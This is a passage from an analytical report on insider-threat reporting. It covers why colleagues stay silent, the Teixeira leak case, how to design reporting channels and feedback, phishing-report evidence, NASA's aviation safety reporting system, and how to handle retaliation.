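People also contradict themselves about whether they would report a coworker. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, analysed interviews from 16 financial services organisations and found confusion about how to report. Some participants said both that they would report a coworker and that they wouldn't. Employees wanted to report worrying conduct, "but not at their own expense". A yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded only one of those answers, probably that they would report.

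*In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (Davison, 2024) lists remedies that Holden and colleagues suggest, including clear policies, consistent enforcement and incentives to report. An incentive could offset some of the personal drawbacks of reporting, but it could also tempt people to report colleagues they merely dislike. It would therefore have to reward good faith and careful observation more than the number of colleagues reported.

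People's willingness to report a colleague may depend as much on who the colleague is as on what they do. Red Goat, a cybersecurity company, asked 1,145 people in various countries and industries how likely they were to report someone in five increasingly serious situations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the mildest signs included withdrawn behaviour and criticism of the company on social media. In the most serious situation, the person kept strange hours and brought unauthorised people into the building. In that case, 97% would report a contractor and 96% a new employee, but only 14% would report a senior member of staff. Respondents were reluctant to report friends and colleagues however serious the conduct was.

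This is a company survey of stated intentions, and the 97% is hard to believe as a forecast, given that at most 39% of the employees in MITRE's experiment reported an actual stranger. The contrast between 97% and 14% is more informative because both figures come from the same survey and concern the same conduct. Red Goat's Piers Shearman concludes that powerful people "will not be reported", which goes too far. Fear may not explain the whole difference, because an employee could reasonably suppose that a director who brings in visitors at night has permission.

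If real reports follow even a weaker version of this pattern, they will make contractors and newcomers appear riskier than they are, and senior staff, who often have the widest access, appear safer than they are. A security team that uses past reports to decide whom to watch would then make this distortion worse.

### Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His job gave him access to top-secret networks, but he had no need to read the intelligence on them. The FBI assessed that he began posting classified information on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. Agents arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year, and a judge sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

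The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four times when people in the unit saw something wrong.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira was viewing intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop his research; wrote a memo |
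| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some with apparently top-secret information | Told his supervisor; ordered him to stop; wrote a memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Told his supervisor; wrote a memo; told squadron leaders about three of the four incidents |

Nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it, and nobody reported the first three incidents to the proper security official. After the fourth incident, the unit discussed the concerns internally, then gave security officials a "substantially minimized version" of them and none of the memos. The officials took no further action. The account became milder at each stage, so the people who could restrict his access knew the least about what had happened.

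The inspector general found several reasons for the silence. The members who knew the most feared that security officials might "overreact". The reporting rules were inconsistent, and some members wrongly believed that telling a supervisor was enough. Some thought that a top-secret clearance entitled people to read whatever they could find. The unit had also invited its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, which made it less clear what Teixeira was allowed to know. Formal discipline for members on federal duty had to go through an office in Maryland, which caused a delay that an informal memo avoided.

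These reasons deserve some caution, because people under investigation will prefer to describe themselves as confused or kind. The inspector general did not accept confusion as a full explanation. He concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do it. Nearly seven months passed between the sticky note and the arrest, and the leaks might have ended several months earlier if any of the three had come forward.

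The unit handled the early steps of the five well. Its members noticed his conduct and by September considered it serious enough to order him to stop. More training in how to spot warning signs would have added little, at least for those who wrote the memos. They needed to know that a memo in a squadron file does not count as a report, and they needed some reason to expect security to respond in a measured way. Other failures had nothing to do with colleagues' silence. For example, nobody told the unit about the negative information his background check had turned up.

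The Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. It relieved the wing commander, permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended, and gave the intelligence group's mission to other units. Investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the leaks themselves. The punishments presumably encouraged others to report promptly. But they may also have discouraged anyone who had already kept quiet about a colleague for six months, since reporting now meant admitting the delay.

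### Which explanations hold up

Ambiguity has the broadest support as an explanation for silence. It appears in the focus groups, in Holden and colleagues' interviews and in the confusion over Teixeira's access. Wood and Marshall-Mies give an older example from the US Navy. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, who was part of a spy ring, saw him copy a sensitive communications line and knew that he took classified papers home, but they assumed that he was keeping up with his work. In contrast, a coworker reported the naval analyst Jonathan Pollard, who was spying for Israel, after seeing him carry top-secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon and get into a car with his wife.

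People do not always report conduct even when it is clear. Caputo and colleagues describe the LinkedIn approach as unambiguous, but only about a third of the employees reported it. The higher reporting rate for bribery in the 1992 survey is also hard to interpret, because bribery is both clearer and more serious than misuse of an official position. Better examples might convince people that an event matters but still not lead them to act.

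Loyalty is harder to measure. In a review summarised by Wood and Marshall-Mies, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood to despise informers, and that directives will overcome this only for flagrant violations. Robert Giacalone, who reviewed research on whistleblowing and similar subjects for the same project, also expected little reporting, but thought that clear rules, training and visible protection could raise it somewhat. The Merit Systems Protection Board's surveys give Giacalone some support. Among federal employees who saw fraud, waste or abuse, the share who reported it rose from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, a period that included a new law to protect whistleblowers. The law may not have caused the increase, but a rise that large in nine years means that a taboo against informing can change at least somewhat.

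Sarbin's argument is strongest for personal troubles, where loyalty is mixed with fear of harming someone innocent. Supervisors in the focus groups were mostly trying to protect people they thought harmless from an office they thought harsh. The people around Teixeira gave a similar reason. This fear depends on how the security office behaves, so an organisation can reduce it. A lecture about duty probably won't persuade an employee to report a colleague if the last person they reported lost her clearance over a debt.

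Fear of retaliation is reasonable. In the 1992 survey, two-fifths of those who reported fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. That rate may not apply to reports about a peer, because the most common complaint was about a badly managed programme, which often means criticising one's own boss. Red Goat's 14% for senior staff also fits a fear of powerful colleagues. But that fear does not explain why people ignored a recruiter they had never met.

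Some federal employees said they stayed silent because they believed nothing would happen if they reported, and the supervisor whose warning officials dismissed had learned this from experience. Both this belief and the seemingly opposite fear, that security will overreact, can come from not knowing what the security office does with a report. Supervisors told PERSEREC that even local security offices heard nothing back from the central office that decided cases. When people can't see the usual outcome, they may judge by the worst story they have heard.

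The ranking of these reasons is uncertain because most of the evidence is self-reported, and much of it comes from American defence and government workplaces. Some findings have recurred, though. Experts interviewed for PERSEREC (2019) about reporting by supervisors asked for clearer policy and better relations between supervisors and security managers, much as experts had in 2003. Some also wanted to hold people more accountable for reporting. Greater accountability might have prompted the three people in Teixeira's chain who knew their duty to report, but it can't help someone who never recognised a problem.

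After an incident, an organisation can look for the step at which reporting failed by asking the people nearby what they saw, how they interpreted it, whose job they thought it was to act, where they would have reported it and what they expected to happen next. The questions should come in that order, because starting with fear suggests an answer. The interviewer should come from outside the security team and explain beforehand what will remain confidential. Promising complete secrecy would be dishonest if the law or the organisation's rules require the interviewer to pass on serious misconduct.

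### When silence is reasonable

In 1985 a US Defense Department commission noted that in virtually every recent espionage case, a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have affected the spy's access. This is a weaker argument for reporting more than it seems, because it leaves out the employees who behaved in similar ways and were not spies.

Suppose that two of the four harmful insiders in the firm of 20,000 visibly drink heavily, as do 5% of everyone else. If colleagues reported every case, the team would receive about 1,000 reports about innocent people and two about insiders. Now suppose that one of the four keeps copying down secrets after being ordered to stop, and that 1 in 10,000 innocent employees does the same. The team would then receive about three reports, one of them about an insider. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a colleague who reports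 the copying but not the drinking may be making a sensible distinction.

Reports can also do harm when the reporter has bad motives. One supervisor told PERSEREC that security was the quickest way to get rid of people, because human resources could take years. The supervisor also told a story about an employee who had pulled a knife, and removing him quickly made sense, but the same shortcut would work against an employee who was merely difficult.

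Wood and Marshall-Mies recommend a short list of serious behaviours that everyone must report, with examples, and a separate route to help for personal problems. This fits what people already seem willing to do. The weakness of this approach is that some personal problems come before serious harm. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said in a prison interview that he wished somebody had told his supervisor he wasn't coping, and that this would have stopped him for a while. He had an obvious reason to share the blame, and most people who aren't coping never spy. But he wished for help, which a colleague could have sought for him without accusing him of anything.

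When someone is breaking security rules, talking to them privately is a poor substitute for reporting them. Teixeira's colleagues and superiors told him to stop in September and again in October, but by January he was viewing intelligence again. He reportedly began taking documents home to photograph because he feared being caught copying them at work. The warnings may have made him more careful about where he copied documents.

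## Making it easy to raise a concern

A witness who is willing to speak up still has to work out whether what she saw matters, whom to tell, and whether the colleague she reports will learn her name. An organisation can design its reporting channel to answer most of these questions in advance. A good channel should stop the organisation losing reports from people who were ready to make them, though it won't remove the reluctance to inform on a friend.

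### What to ask people to report

The simplest way to ask for reports is to leave open what people should report. CDSE's *Insider Threat Awareness*, an official US training course, tells people, "If you see or hear something, say something." Executive Order 12968, on access to classified information, is almost as broad. Under the order, according to the Military.com guide *Clearance Holders' Reporting Responsibilities*, employees should report "any information that raises doubts" about a colleague's access. An article in HSToday argues that such requests suit events with no likely innocent explanation, such as a smoking car abandoned at a junction. They work badly for a coworker whose schedule has changed, because people change their hours for many reasons.

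PERSEREC created Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials (CORE), a short list of serious acts that people should report at once, as Wood and Marshall-Mies had recommended. Cyberwar.nl's *U.S. DoD Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* dates the list to 2005. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* gives the reasoning that people often hesitate or say nothing when they have to make a judgement call, so the acts on the list should need "little or no speculation". This reasoning is plausible, but it is not evidence that reporting increased.

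In *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, Wood, Crawford and Lang compared the policies then in force, for a companion report, to see where they overlapped and which took precedence. Few employees could do that themselves. The rules are still long. The U.S. Army's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2025) has at least four tables of reportable incidents, contacts and behaviours. An insider-threat team may need all of them to classify a report, but employees need guidance short enough to remember.

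Even CORE includes an item that a witness may be unable to judge. HSToday points to the one about removing classified material from the work area "without appropriate authorization". Colleagues in a shared office often have different duties and levels of access, so a witness who sees a man leave with a folder usually can't tell whether he has permission. The article also criticises a CDSE example in which a coworker shows off an expensive watch and becomes uncomfortable when asked how he could afford it. The witness would have to know what the watch cost and whether it was a gift, and treat embarrassment as a sign of guilt.

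Other official lists have the same weakness. One from the US Army includes "unnecessary copying" and being "disgruntled to the point of wanting to retaliate". According to the National Law Review, a US directive requires contractors to report colleagues who have "unexplained affluence" or suspected mental health issues that may affect their ability to protect secrets.

When an item depends on motive or permission, witnesses will interpret what they saw according to how they feel about the colleague, so who gets reported depends partly on who is popular. A better item describes something that two strangers would agree they had seen. The alternatives in this table are suggestions, not official wording.

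| Item | What the witness must guess | Observable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Disgruntled to the point of wanting to retaliate" (U.S. Army) | Motive | Says that he will destroy files, leak them or hurt someone |
| "Unnecessary copying" (U.S. Army) | Whether the work required it | Photographs a classified document or screen |
| Removal "without appropriate authorization" (CORE) | Permission | Sends classified files to a personal email account |
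| "Unexplained affluence" (contractor directive) | Income, savings and gifts | None; leave this to financial checks |
| Suspected mental health issues (contractor directive) | A diagnosis | None; offer help, and report any threat |

Permission is easier to check than motive because the organisation keeps records of it. The witness can report the act, and the team can look up whether the person was allowed to do it. But this works only if permitted cases are rare. Suppose 40 couriers at the firm of 20,000 each carry confidential material out of the building once a week. If colleagues reported every trip, the team would receive about 2,000 harmless reports a year. A listed act should therefore be something almost nobody has permission to do, as is true of opening a decoy.

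An organisation covered by the directive can't drop the vague items, but it can add examples and a number to call. A short list also leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of, and HSToday warns that lessons from past cases can bias what people look for. The list should set out what employees must report without limiting what they may ask about.

### Asking for advice first

One supervisor in PERSEREC's focus groups called Security whenever unsure if something was reportable. An organisation can offer everyone this kind of advice. The caller describes the situation without naming anybody, and an adviser says whether it is worth reporting. The adviser opens no case and records only the type of question. Over time, these records will show which parts of the list confuse people.

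Such a call might have helped in Jack Teixeira's unit. Months before his arrest, an adviser could have taken a minute to correct the confusion about what his clearance allowed.

At the start of a call, the adviser should tell callers which subjects can't be kept private, such as a threat of violence. At the end, the adviser should tell them whether the call counts as a report, so that they don't repeat the mistake of Teixeira's colleagues who told only a supervisor.

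The advice line's obvious weakness is that a caller may learn that the conduct is serious and then hang up. The organisation would know that something had happened but not who had done it, though without the line it might not know even that. The case for consultation rests mostly on reasoning, so an organisation that tries it should count how many callers go on to make a report, if it can do so without identifying them.

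### Where reports should go

Coworkers in PERSEREC's focus groups differed on whom they would tell about a concern. Some would speak only to a supervisor they knew, and others would go straight to a contact in Security. Some workers saw their supervisor only once a year, and some didn't know that a security manager existed.

The Military.com guide advises people to report to the office they trust most to act and to protect their identity. That is sensible advice for the reporter, but it can scatter reports about one person across several offices. The organisation can keep that choice and still collect the reports in one place if everyone who receives a concern forwards it to a single intake point within a day. They should forward the reporter's own words, since the account of Teixeira's conduct became milder as it moved up. Employees also need a route that avoids their supervisor, and another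 that avoids the insider-threat team, in case the concern is about one of them.

A telephone hotline may do little by itself. Wood and Marshall-Mies found that more than half of the 20 agencies they studied had at least one, but employees rarely if ever used them for security concerns. Most were meant for reporting fraud, waste and abuse, so the finding doesn't show that people would ignore a hotline advertised for security. None of the agencies kept figures on use, which made it hard for them to know what was working.

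### A button for suspicious emails

The best evidence on how effort affects reporting comes from research on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install harmful software. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran an experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. From July 2019 to October 2020, 14,773 employees received simulated phishing emails among their normal mail. The company also gave about 21,000 employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages.

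Reports of simulated emails often came quickly, with about 10% arriving within five minutes of delivery, 20% within fifteen minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Reporting did not decline over the fifteen months, but 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer, so most had little opportunity to get tired of it.

Lain and colleagues put the average accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Those figures apparently include the simulated emails, which were suspicious by design. Employees also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% or so were something worse. Without simulated emails, a team will probably find that fewer than two-thirds of its reports are right.

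The reports were still useful. In the last five months, 918 of them were about real phishing, and the researchers traced 252 large campaigns from them. The workload was small because a second filter sorted the reports automatically. Staff decided only 689 of the 7,191 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the filter 50 times.

Much of this success depends on conditions that don't hold for reports about people. A phishing campaign reaches many employees, and only one has to report it. Employees who often used computers reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails they received. If 100 people each had an independent 22% chance of reporting a message, at least one report would be virtually certain. If only two colleagues saw somebody photograph a secret document, the chance would be 39%, and both of them might be his friends. A false report about an email also harms nobody. Software can inspect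 a suspicious email, but it can't determine whether an odd remark in a meeting was innocent.

The study therefore supports making reporting quick, but it doesn't show that reports about colleagues will be accurate or easy to sort, or that a button suits everyone. Employees who rarely used computers reported 10% of the simulated emails, and those who used one specialised program for repetitive work reported 8%. They may have reported less partly because they didn't recognise phishing. Even so, a channel available only in office software is a poor choice for guards, cleaners and warehouse staff, who may be the only people around when an insider works late. They need a phone number and somebody they can talk to in person.

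### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

A reporter's identity can have three levels of protection.

| Type of report | Who knows the reporter's name | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The team, and possibly the person reported | The team can ask questions and may use the reporter as a witness |
| Confidential | A few members of the team | The team can ask questions but has to protect the source |
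| Anonymous | Nobody on the team | The team can ask questions only if the channel allows replies |

Even specialists confuse anonymity with confidentiality. Wood and Marshall-Mies called for anonymity in the heading of one recommendation, then described a system in which security managers would know the reporter's name. Someone who was promised anonymity and then gets a call from Security will justifiably feel deceived.

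There is some evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting. Researchers interviewed 13 organisations for *A Preliminary Examination of Insider Threat Programs in the U.S. Private Sector* (2013), a report from INSA, an association for the intelligence and security industry. Companies said that a confidential channel had increased reports of suspicious incidents, but INSA gave no figures for the increase and warned that its sample was not representative. The interviews also don't show whether the extra reports were useful.

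Anonymity makes follow-up harder. State Department OIG's *Fraud Indicators* (2026) warns employees that the office may be less able to handle and resolve a matter if they stay anonymous. The office also promises not to disclose an employee's identity without consent, unless an investigation makes disclosure unavoidable. That exception may deter some people, but stating it beforehand is better than breaking an absolute promise later. Some employees will doubt any promise of confidentiality. One coworker told PERSEREC that "somehow people find out that you have reported".

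The team loses less through anonymity when a report describes something it can check. The outside tip that reopened the inquiry into Linwei Ding concerned a particular event, so Google could check it regardless of who sent it. If an anonymous note says only that a colleague seems bitter, the team has nothing to check and nobody to ask. Listing observable acts therefore helps anonymous reporters too. An online form can also give the reporter a case number and password, so the team can ask questions without learning the reporter's name.

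Leaving out the reporter's name may not hide their identity from the person reported. If three people were in the room, he can probably guess which of the other two spoke up. Investigators can reduce this risk by looking for the same facts in records before they interview him, and by asking about the records instead of the scene the reporter described.

Organisations can reasonably keep reports confidential by default, accept anonymous ones, and ask for a named statement only when a case needs it. This is a judgement about the trade-offs, and there is too little evidence to say which arrangement produces the most useful reports.

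### What the reporter hears back

Coworkers told PERSEREC that they would welcome a letter or email confirming that Security had received their information. Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that security managers at least acknowledge every report and, where appropriate, tell the reporter the outcome. They set no deadline, but an organisation should, because an acknowledgement that arrives after three weeks does little to reassure an anxious employee. A sensible start would be an automatic receipt, a reply from a person within two working days and a date for the next message.

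The phishing study offers only weak evidence that feedback encourages people to report again. Some employees were supposed to hear the result of every report, and others only when they had reported a harmless email. Lain and colleagues found that the 2,046 people who received positive feedback reported more emails than 2,201 who didn't. But the group without positive feedback included employees who were supposed to hear every result but had reported only harmless emails. Someone who sends ten reports is more likely to include a real threat than someone who sends one, so frequent reporters would have tended to end up in the positive-feedback group even if feedback had no effect. It would have been fairer to compare all employees by the type of feedback the company originally assigned them.

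The coworker who suggested an email also wanted it to say that everything was OK. A team shouldn't promise that, because that assurance would reveal the result of an inquiry into a colleague and might be wrong. The closing message can tell the reporter that someone has examined the report, whether the team needs anything else, and how to add information. It should use the same words whatever the outcome.

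Reporters may find this unsatisfying, and focus group participants said that not knowing the outcome damaged morale. The team can partly make up for it by publishing yearly totals, including how many reports it closed without contacting the person reported, as long as the numbers are large enough that no one can be identified.

### When easier reporting brings too many reports

The main objection is that an easy channel will attract false reports and move the overload from software alerts to human ones. The phishing button gives some reason for concern, since employees used it to report about 16 ordinary emails a day. People will presumably be more hesitant to report a colleague than an email, but that doesn't guarantee that false reports will be few.

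Suppose the firm of 20,000 people makes reporting easier and receives 400 reports a year about colleagues, or eight a week. At two hours each, they would take 800 hours, about half of one person's working year, which the firm can manage. The more serious problem is that nearly all the reports would be about innocent people, because the firm has only four harmful insiders.

A structured form can reduce some of the work. It needs to ask only what the reporter saw, when and where it happened, and how she knows. An analyst can then separate direct observation from rumour without a long phone call. Answers still need checking, because people can be wrong even about their own recent actions. In the phishing study, in 13% of reports about simulated emails, the reporter claimed to have opened the link or attachment but the company had no record of it. Some of those people may have been right, because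 for three of the eight emails the company couldn't detect when someone only opened the attachment.

More questions would make the form more useful to the analyst, but people would be less inclined to fill it in. PERSEREC (2019) judged structured assessment tools unsuitable for use across the whole cleared workforce, but an excellent example for people in high-risk positions. For everyone else, it makes sense to keep the form short and phone reporters who agree to a call.

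Grouping reports by person also helps, because two separate concerns about one employee deserve more attention than either alone. But even if the 400 reports fell at random among 20,000 people, about four pairs would concern the same person. The true number would be higher, because employees who are unpopular or whose jobs look odd to outsiders attract more reports. If two colleagues discussed an incident before reporting it, their reports are also closer to one report than two.

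The analyst can quickly close a report that describes no specific event, or one that a reliable record explains. Nobody needs to tell the employee's manager, and the closed report should not count against the employee. The team might keep it for a limited time in case another arrives about the same person, although this means holding unproven allegations about hundreds of innocent people.

These measures won't work as well as the email filter did. Many reports about people will be too specific to dismiss but impossible to confirm or rule out from records, and those will take the most time. A malicious reporter can also fill in a structured form convincingly. If one listed act produces dozens of reports and none uncovers a real problem, the team should reword or remove that item, as it would adjust a detector with too many false alerts.

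### A specimen report

Marta, a technician at the firm, sees her colleague Owen hold his phone up to a screen in a laboratory where cameras are forbidden. The next morning she opens the reporting form, which has no box for a colleague's motive, and chooses the confidential option. She writes that Owen photographed his screen in Laboratory 4 at about 18:15 on Tuesday, that she saw it from the next bench, and that she couldn't read what was on the screen.

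Marta gets an automatic receipt with a case number. At 11:00 an intake analyst calls to ask how many photographs Owen took and whether anyone else was there. She thinks he took two, and she saw nobody else. The analyst asks her not to question Owen or watch him. *Espionage*, a leaflet from the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS), similarly advises coworkers not to run their own investigation and, preferably, not to alert the person they suspect.

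Photographing a screen is on the firm's list, so the analyst can't close the report just by reading it. She searches for earlier reports about Owen and finds none. The monitoring software recorded one large file transfer in March, but the display shows that most people in his job have a similar entry.

The analyst then looks for records that Owen couldn't have changed. The IT service desk has a ticket from 18:05 on Tuesday, in which he reported that his design program had crashed. A support technician asked for a photograph of the error message, and Owen sent two at 18:17. Both show the error message and no design data. He could have taken other pictures, so she also checks the computer's log. The program crashed at 18:02 and didn't restart until 18:40, and no other confidential file was open in between.

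On Thursday the analyst closes the report as real activity with a harmless reason and records the service desk and the computer log as her sources. She doesn't contact Owen or his manager. She asks the service desk, without mentioning the report, to stop requesting photographs from any laboratory where cameras are forbidden.

That afternoon the team sends Marta a message to thank her, tell her that it has examined her report and needs nothing more, and ask her to quote the case number if she wants to add anything. She doesn't learn about the crash or the ticket. If there had been no service desk ticket, the analyst would have passed the case to an investigator, and Marta's message would have included a date for the next update.

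## Building a culture in which reporting is safe

When a report ends as well as Marta's did, almost nobody hears about it. Owen doesn't know that anyone suspected him, and Marta has no story to tell. Colleagues mostly hear about the reports that ended badly, and those stories affect whether they report concerns themselves.

Suppose the firm of 20,000 closes 375 of its 400 yearly reports without contacting the person reported. It interviews the other 25 people and dismisses five. One report in 80 has led to a dismissal, but colleagues know only about the 25 interviews, so to them the rate looks like one in five. People may overestimate the risk to their security clearances in a similar way. Lang (2022), in *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, says that only 5 in 100,000 people lose or fail to get a US clearance solely because of a psychological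 issue. He also cites a survey in which a third of American workers worried about the consequences of seeking help for their mental health.

Witnesses who aren't sure what they saw will keep quiet if reports seem to lead only to punishment. Even people with serious concerns will give up on reporting if nothing seems to come of it.

Lang, who directed PERSEREC when he wrote the article, recommends a non-punitive process with transparent outcomes. No process can be entirely non-punitive, since some reports uncover theft. His more practical advice is to send imminent threats to security or the police, send people with personal struggles to someone who can support them, and quickly clear everyone else.

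### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and everyone on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

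The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. But it could also suspend pilots' licences, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised this role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore funds the programme, and NASA has run it since April 1976. NASA doesn't allow the programme's analysts to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

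A pilot who reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) writes her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything that could identify her or anyone else involved and destroy the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Returning the strip removes her name from NASA's files and gives her proof that she reported.

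She may need that proof to avoid a penalty. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- The event involved no crime or accident and did not show that she lacks the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
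- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to use the report itself against her, though it can act on evidence from elsewhere. Neither promise covers crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of either to the authorities without removing the names.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some of the changes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. NASA also publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter, so people can see that somebody reads the reports. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

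### Why it suits mistakes better than betrayal

The system works partly because the FAA can correct a misleading chart without knowing which pilot misread it. An insider-threat team that deleted every name from its reports would have almost nothing to investigate. The waiver also rewards people for admitting their own mistakes, so it offers nothing to a witness such as Marta, who has none to admit. If Owen had been stealing designs, his conduct would have been deliberate and probably criminal, and the waiver excludes both kinds of conduct.

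An organisation can still copy the approach for honest mistakes. Suppose an employee sends a confidential file to the wrong address. The firm could promise not to discipline him formally if it was an accident, he has no similar finding in the past five years and he reports it promptly. Ten days would be too slow because the recipient could open the file within minutes, so one working day after he notices seems more sensible. The team then gets a chance to recover the file and learns the cause of any alert that the email set off.

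A thief could abuse leniency for self-reported mistakes by reporting one upload as a mistake to hide the rest. A team could follow the FAA, whose waiver covers only accidental violations and leaves the regulator free to act on other evidence. The team should also check the logs before it accepts an employee's account of a mistake, which Google did not do when Linwei Ding first explained his uploads.

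A waiver might also help witnesses who have waited too long, as some members of Jack Teixeira's unit had. An organisation could promise a reduced penalty to late reporters who took no part in the wrongdoing and come forward before an investigation starts. Removing the penalty altogether might encourage people to wait. The aviation system offers no evidence on this, because its reporters are rarely in that position.

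### Just culture and psychological safety

Safety researchers use the term "just culture" for an organisation that treats honest mistakes differently from reckless or deliberate harm. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described an atmosphere of trust that encourages people to share safety information, and in which everyone knows the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. One test he discussed is whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent the next mistake.

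Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues in *Just Culture* that who draws the line between an honest mistake and negligence matters more than where it falls. A manager whose staffing cuts led to a mistake has a reason to call it negligence. This conflict of interest is a serious concern in insider-threat work, where the team often has to judge intent. A partial answer is to have someone outside the employee's chain of command decide, using written criteria that staff have already seen.

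Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning the boss. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, who popularised the idea, came to it through a study of eight hospital units published in 1996. She expected the better teams to make fewer medication errors, but units with better leadership and working relationships tended to have higher recorded error rates. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest. Interviews suggested that nurses in some units discussed mistakes openly, while those in others hid them for fear of blame. With only eight units and no complete count of errors, Edmondson couldn't rule out that the better-led teams made more of them.

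A rise in reports can therefore mean better reporting, more harm or more activity. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights rather than because pilots became less candid. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the 2023 surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", although that year's 106,087 reports only brought the total back to roughly its 2019 level.

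An organisation should track reports per employee and compare the trend with a separate measure of harm. If reports per employee double while the number of incidents discovered in other ways stays level, people are probably reporting more of what they see.

Surveys can help to find departments where people are afraid to report. In *The Difference is Human*, Babie (2023), who leads the insider-threat team at GE Gas Power, suggests asking staff directly whether they feel comfortable reporting unusual behaviour or broken rules. The question is easy to ask, but the answers only weakly predict what people will do. Lang cites an experiment in which only 20% of the people who had said they would report sexual harassment did so, even though they only had to click a link.

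### Retaliation

People will stop reporting if they see someone suffer for it, and the 1992 survey of US federal employees suggests that many people who report do suffer. Dismissal is easy to recognise, but a manager can also retaliate with a poor review or a dull assignment and give a plausible reason for either.

Someone outside the reporter's chain of command can check for retaliation by comparing the reporter's reviews, pay and assignments over the following year with those of colleagues in similar jobs. Including confidential reporters means telling that person their names, which adds another way for the names to get out. Ostracism won't appear in these records, so someone should also ask reporters a few months later how things have gone.

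Reporting a colleague shouldn't protect an employee from all discipline, because employees who expect to be fired would then have a reason to accuse someone. For about a year after a report, a second manager who doesn't know about it could review any penalty proposed for the person who made it. If that manager would impose the same penalty on any other employee for the same conduct, the firm has better grounds for going ahead. These precautions are common sense, but there is little direct evidence on how well they work.

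### Help as an outcome

Lang says that more than 200 Americans have been convicted of spying since the Second World War, and that all but one appear to have started government work without intending harm. If so, something changed later, such as their finances, loyalties or view of their employer. A report about a struggling colleague could lead to debt advice, medical leave or a fair hearing for a grievance, well before any offence.

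The main research on this approach comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) first rated the attitudes of three past insiders. All three felt unsupported by their organisations, two were disengaged from their jobs, and only one got on badly with coworkers. But the researchers had chosen cases of disgruntled insiders, so the first result is not surprising.

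They then surveyed insider-threat professionals, one from each organisation, and got usable answers from 23. Each estimated how supported their organisation's staff felt and how often staff committed computer-related theft or sabotage. On five-point scales, one more point of support was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (a slope of −1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.71 to −0.41). The association with fair treatment was weaker, with a slope of −0.35 (−0.78 to −0.12).

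Each respondent estimated both support and misbehaviour, so people gloomy about their employer could have produced the pattern by rating support low and misbehaviour high. It is also unclear which caused which, because an organisation that has suffered thefts may become less generous to its staff. Only 22% of respondents answered every question. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to other organisations and do not establish cause.

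Their simulation of a workforce of about 1,000 adds little evidence. Improving satisfaction by 50% cut incidents over 20 years from about six to three. In the model, though, only disgruntled employees attack, so reducing disgruntlement was bound to reduce attacks.

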